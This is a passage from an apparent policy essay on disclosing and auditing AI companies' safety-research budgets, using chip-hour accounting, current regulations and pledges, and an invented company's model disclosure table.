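Other safety costs may appear elsewhere in the accounts. Fennick's $96 million of safety research compute would fall under research and development. Fennick would probably count the filters that check customers' requests as a cost of serving customers, and the lawyers who write its safety policies as an administrative cost. An analyst couldn't work out the safety programme's total cost from Fennick's published accounts.

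In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US accounting rules, told listed companies to break down their main expense lines by type of cost, such as employee pay and depreciation. The rule doesn't require companies to report safety spending separately. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first use it in their annual reports for 2027. Those reports will show how much of a research budget goes on pay, but they may not show how much goes on compute if the company rents its chips, because cloud bills aren't one of the required types. The company could include them in a remainder that it only has to describe in words.

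A rule on business segments could occasionally lead a company to disclose its safety spending. Companies must disclose significant expenses that they regularly report to the executive who divides resources among their segments. If Fennick's chief executive received a safety total every month, and the sum was significant, the company might have to publish it. The rule also gives a finance department that wants to keep the total private a reason to leave it out of the monthly report.

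No publicly traded AI company seems to publish a separate figure for AI safety research in its accounts. The nearest precedent is from the social media company Facebook, now Meta, which said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Much of that work was finding and removing harmful posts. The company gave the figure in a blog post, and readers had no way to check what it covered.

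Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains why the company's safety research is recorded in the same accounts as everything else. Anthropic does safety and interpretability research in-house because, it says, the work has both public benefit and "for-profit value". The separate public benefit fund is meant for other things, such as large donations to nonprofits.

### What AI laws and pledges ask for

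California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company tests for danger, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. It doesn't have to give a budget or a headcount, so two companies could publish almost identical plans even if one had 20 people carrying out its plan and the other had 500.

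The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating budgets. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise that management will oversee how staff, money and computing power are allocated to the people responsible for the most serious risks. They also promise that these resources will be appropriate to the risks, though the code doesn't set an amount. Companies send their detailed safety documents to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most, so a regulator may learn more about a company's resources than its shareholders do.

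The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of controls and notes that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026) is more critical and summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

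The companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Signatories therefore need some safety staff, but the reported terms don't specify how many. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and might be more specific.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Keeping these promises would cost money, but as reported they too are about procedures rather than spending.

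Stricter laws may not add a spending requirement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes US legislation with five elements, none of which is a minimum safety budget: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. To enforce a speed limit, though, a regulator would probably need records of how companies use their compute, and those records could also show how much of it goes to safety.

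Lawmakers have a good reason to prefer requiring procedures to setting a spending minimum, because an inspector can check procedures. A spending minimum would need a legal definition of safety research, which companies would immediately start stretching. But when a law requires only procedures, a hurried test can look much like a thorough one on paper. Requiring companies to report what they spent on each procedure, without setting a minimum, would help readers tell the two apart.

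### What the voluntary reports measure

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to tell its shareholders, at least every two years, how well it is pursuing its stated purpose. The directors choose the standards for measuring this. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in a planned annual series. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work."

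Anthropic organized the report around five goals. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The web page introducing the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, explains this as developing and deploying powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms. The other goals concern safety practices and regulation, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust closes the report with a commentary. None of the headings is about money, staff or compute. Amodei's examples in the foreword show what people achieved with Claude, such as finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.

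Results matter more than budgets, but a company could halve its safety research and still report progress on the first goal that year, because the goal is so large and older projects would still be producing papers. If Anthropic listed the staff and compute behind each goal, readers would see such a cut several years before it affected the results.

Outside report cards have a similar gap. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The Institute gave the evidence to seven experts, who graded the areas they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. It averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

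| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

None of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget, safety staff or safety compute. One tracks the safety research that companies publish, and another covers their support for outside researchers, including funding, mentoring and access to models. The Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey with a section on safety practices, frameworks and teams, but only five of the nine replied.

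The Institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence. It says it couldn't assess some important things, such as spending on the security of model weights, which companies rarely disclose. It also had to assume that official company reports were true.

Fennick could therefore double its safety research and keep the same grade until it published something. It could also raise its grade by explaining itself better. Every company in the table got a higher grade for information sharing than for existential safety. The index is useful for comparing what companies do in public, and it can sometimes expose an extreme case, such as the lack of evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It can't show whether a company with a real team gives that team enough resources.

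### From chip records to a published breakdown

Compute is probably the easiest part of a safety budget for an outsider to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Inspectors can measure chips' speed and memory and see how the chips are connected, and only a few companies own enough chips to matter.

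Dean and Larsen describe how a company could turn its chip records into a public report. Their method is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but most of it would also work for a safety budget.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each record lists the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. Records of research jobs also link to the code and data. When a model answers requests, the record includes the model's name, the amount of text it processed, and the text itself unless the user's terms forbid keeping it. Records also link to each other, so if one of Fennick's coding agents launches an experiment, an auditor can trace the experiment to the agent and vice versa.

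The company then converts all the chip-hours to one unit and uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into categories. Five invented records from Fennick show why the conversion matters. As before, an old chip counts as 0.3 of an Nvidia H100 and a new one as 2.5.

| Job | Chip-hours | H100-hours | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training part of the next model | 400,000 (new) | 1,000,000 | Capability research |
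| Coding agents working for the training team | 60,000 (new) | 150,000 | Capability research |
| Testing whether a model hides its mistakes | 100,000 (old) | 30,000 | Safety research |
| Filtering customers' requests | 40,000 (new) | 100,000 | Running safety cost |
| Spare chips | 200,000 (old) | 60,000 | Idle |

The safety test uses 12.5% of the chip-hours but only 2.2% of the computing power. The coding agents' work would be easy to miscount as serving customers, since both involve running a finished model. Dean and Larsen count such work as capability research when it supports that research.

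Idle chips need their own category because spare machines, machines under repair and newly installed machines can account for a noticeable share of compute. Dean and Larsen put them at 7% in their example. They also list separately the 2% of compute that serves customers whose conversations later help to train a model. Counting that 2% as capability research would raise that category's share from 64% to 66%.

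Next, the company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. The report would explain the method and the conversion rates between chips, estimate the error, and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

A sample of 30 is more likely to reveal large errors than small ones. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capability research, 96% of samples would include at least one capability project. At 5% the chance is 79%, and at 2% it is 45%. With a new sample every two weeks, even a 1% error would almost certainly show up within a year. These odds assume that a reader can recognize a misclassified project from the company's own description of it.

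Dean and Larsen would first put the breakdown in the plan that SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen expect stronger penalties to make companies check their own reports, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't publishing something false.

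Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. The auditor can tell from the records whether the company described its jobs correctly, but also has to find out whether any jobs are missing. Suppose invoices and site visits show that Fennick has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Over two weeks (336 hours), its records should add up to 33.6 million H100-hours. If they add up to only 30 million, Fennick has to explain the missing 11%. This check doesn't cover chips the auditor doesn't know about, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing capability research on compute outside the records.

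### How accurate an audit could be

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a lot to gain by getting around it. With extra safeguards, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. That would be accurate enough to verify the slowdown in their example, which cuts capability R&D from 66% of compute to 20%.

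An error of about 6% may be too large for a safety budget. In the same example, R&D with minimal effects on capability gets 4% of all compute. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be between zero and 10%. If it is 6% of each category, the true share is between about 3.8% and 4.2%, which would be excellent. An audit used for safety budgets should therefore include a separate error estimate for the safety category. The 6% estimate also has not yet been tested in real audits of companies that want to hide something.

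Outside evaluators may see information that they cannot publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. It has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it works with SecureBio and Accenture. Its criteria for an evaluator's independence include owning no shares in the company being evaluated.

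Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A safety share should be easier to publish than METR's evidence, because a single percentage does little to help rivals build a better model. An auditor could confirm Fennick's 4.8% without naming the projects. Readers would still have to trust the auditor about what counted as safety, the most debatable part of the figure. Fennick should therefore let the auditor publish any disagreements with the company's classifications and the amount of compute involved.

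### Whether companies should publish the figures

Outsiders can't check a company's promises without figures. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute for months before anonymous sources told a reporter. If OpenAI had published the team's allocation every quarter, outsiders would have seen the problem in the first or second report, while there was still time to fix it. Companies also need each other's figures to make conditional promises. For example, Fennick can't offer to spend 15% when its rivals do unless it can see what they spend.

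Publishing spending figures often can reveal a company's plans. If safety's share of spending suddenly fell from 6% to 4%, rivals might guess that a large training run had started. Publishing a quarter late would make the figures far less useful to rivals, and investors and job candidates wouldn't lose much by waiting. A regulator enforcing a slowdown would need the figures sooner, but could receive them privately.

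Companies may also start spending money just to raise the figure they report. Suppose Fennick has promised to spend $120 million on safety compute and has spent only $110 million by December. The easiest way to keep the promise is to repeat a large experiment that nobody needs. More efficient research can even lower the figure. If the safety teams found a way to run all their experiments with half the chips, their compute would fall from $96 million to $48 million and their share from 4.8% to about 2.5%. A manager whose bonus depended on the share would have a reason not to look for such savings.

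The risk that managers will distort the figures is a serious objection to publishing a single percentage, but a much weaker one to publishing a fuller account. In a fuller account, a pointless experiment would raise the compute figure without adding staff or findings, and a company could easily explain a real saving if the number of completed projects stayed the same. Companies should publish the figures but keep them out of managers' bonuses. Even if some managers distort the figures, readers can question them more easily than if nothing were published, provided they can see how the company calculated them.

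### A model disclosure

Fennick's disclosure for the year before its proposed budget increase could look like this. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Fennick's entry |
|---|---|
| Period | The full financial year, published three months after it ended |
| Base | $2 billion of compute, excluding another $2 billion used to answer customers' requests |
| Definition | Research whose main purpose is to prevent harm |
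| Safety research compute | $96m: 4.8% of the base, or 2.4% of all compute |
| By quarter | $27m, $26m, $18m, $25m |
| Share of computing power | 4.1% of the base, because the safety teams used older chips |
| Requested, approved and used | $125m, $96m, $96m |
| Safety research staff | 60 of 1,000, counting part-time work as fractions; pay of $30m |
| Grants and outside contracts | $6m |
| Work with other purposes too, not counted | Training on human feedback: $160m, 100 staff. Work against fabricated answers: $60m, 60 staff |
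| Running safety costs, not counted | Misuse filters: $100m, 50 staff. Monitoring of internal agents: $80m, 20 staff |
| Security of model weights, not counted | $4m, 80 staff |
| Same figure last year | 5.0%, under the same definition |
| Uncertainty | Borderline projects could put the total anywhere from $88m to $104m |
| Compute outside these records | None used for research |
| Auditors | An accounting firm matched chip records to invoices and payroll. A nonprofit evaluator reviewed 100 safety projects and disagreed with the classification of four |
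| Auditors' independence | Neither owns Fennick shares or gets more than 1% of its income from Fennick |

Fennick spent $132 million on safety research, counting compute, pay and outside contracts. Readers who prefer a broader definition can add the other rows. Safety compute fell by almost a third in the third quarter, so readers who suspect that the company takes chips from its safety teams when chips are scarce can check what Fennick released that summer.
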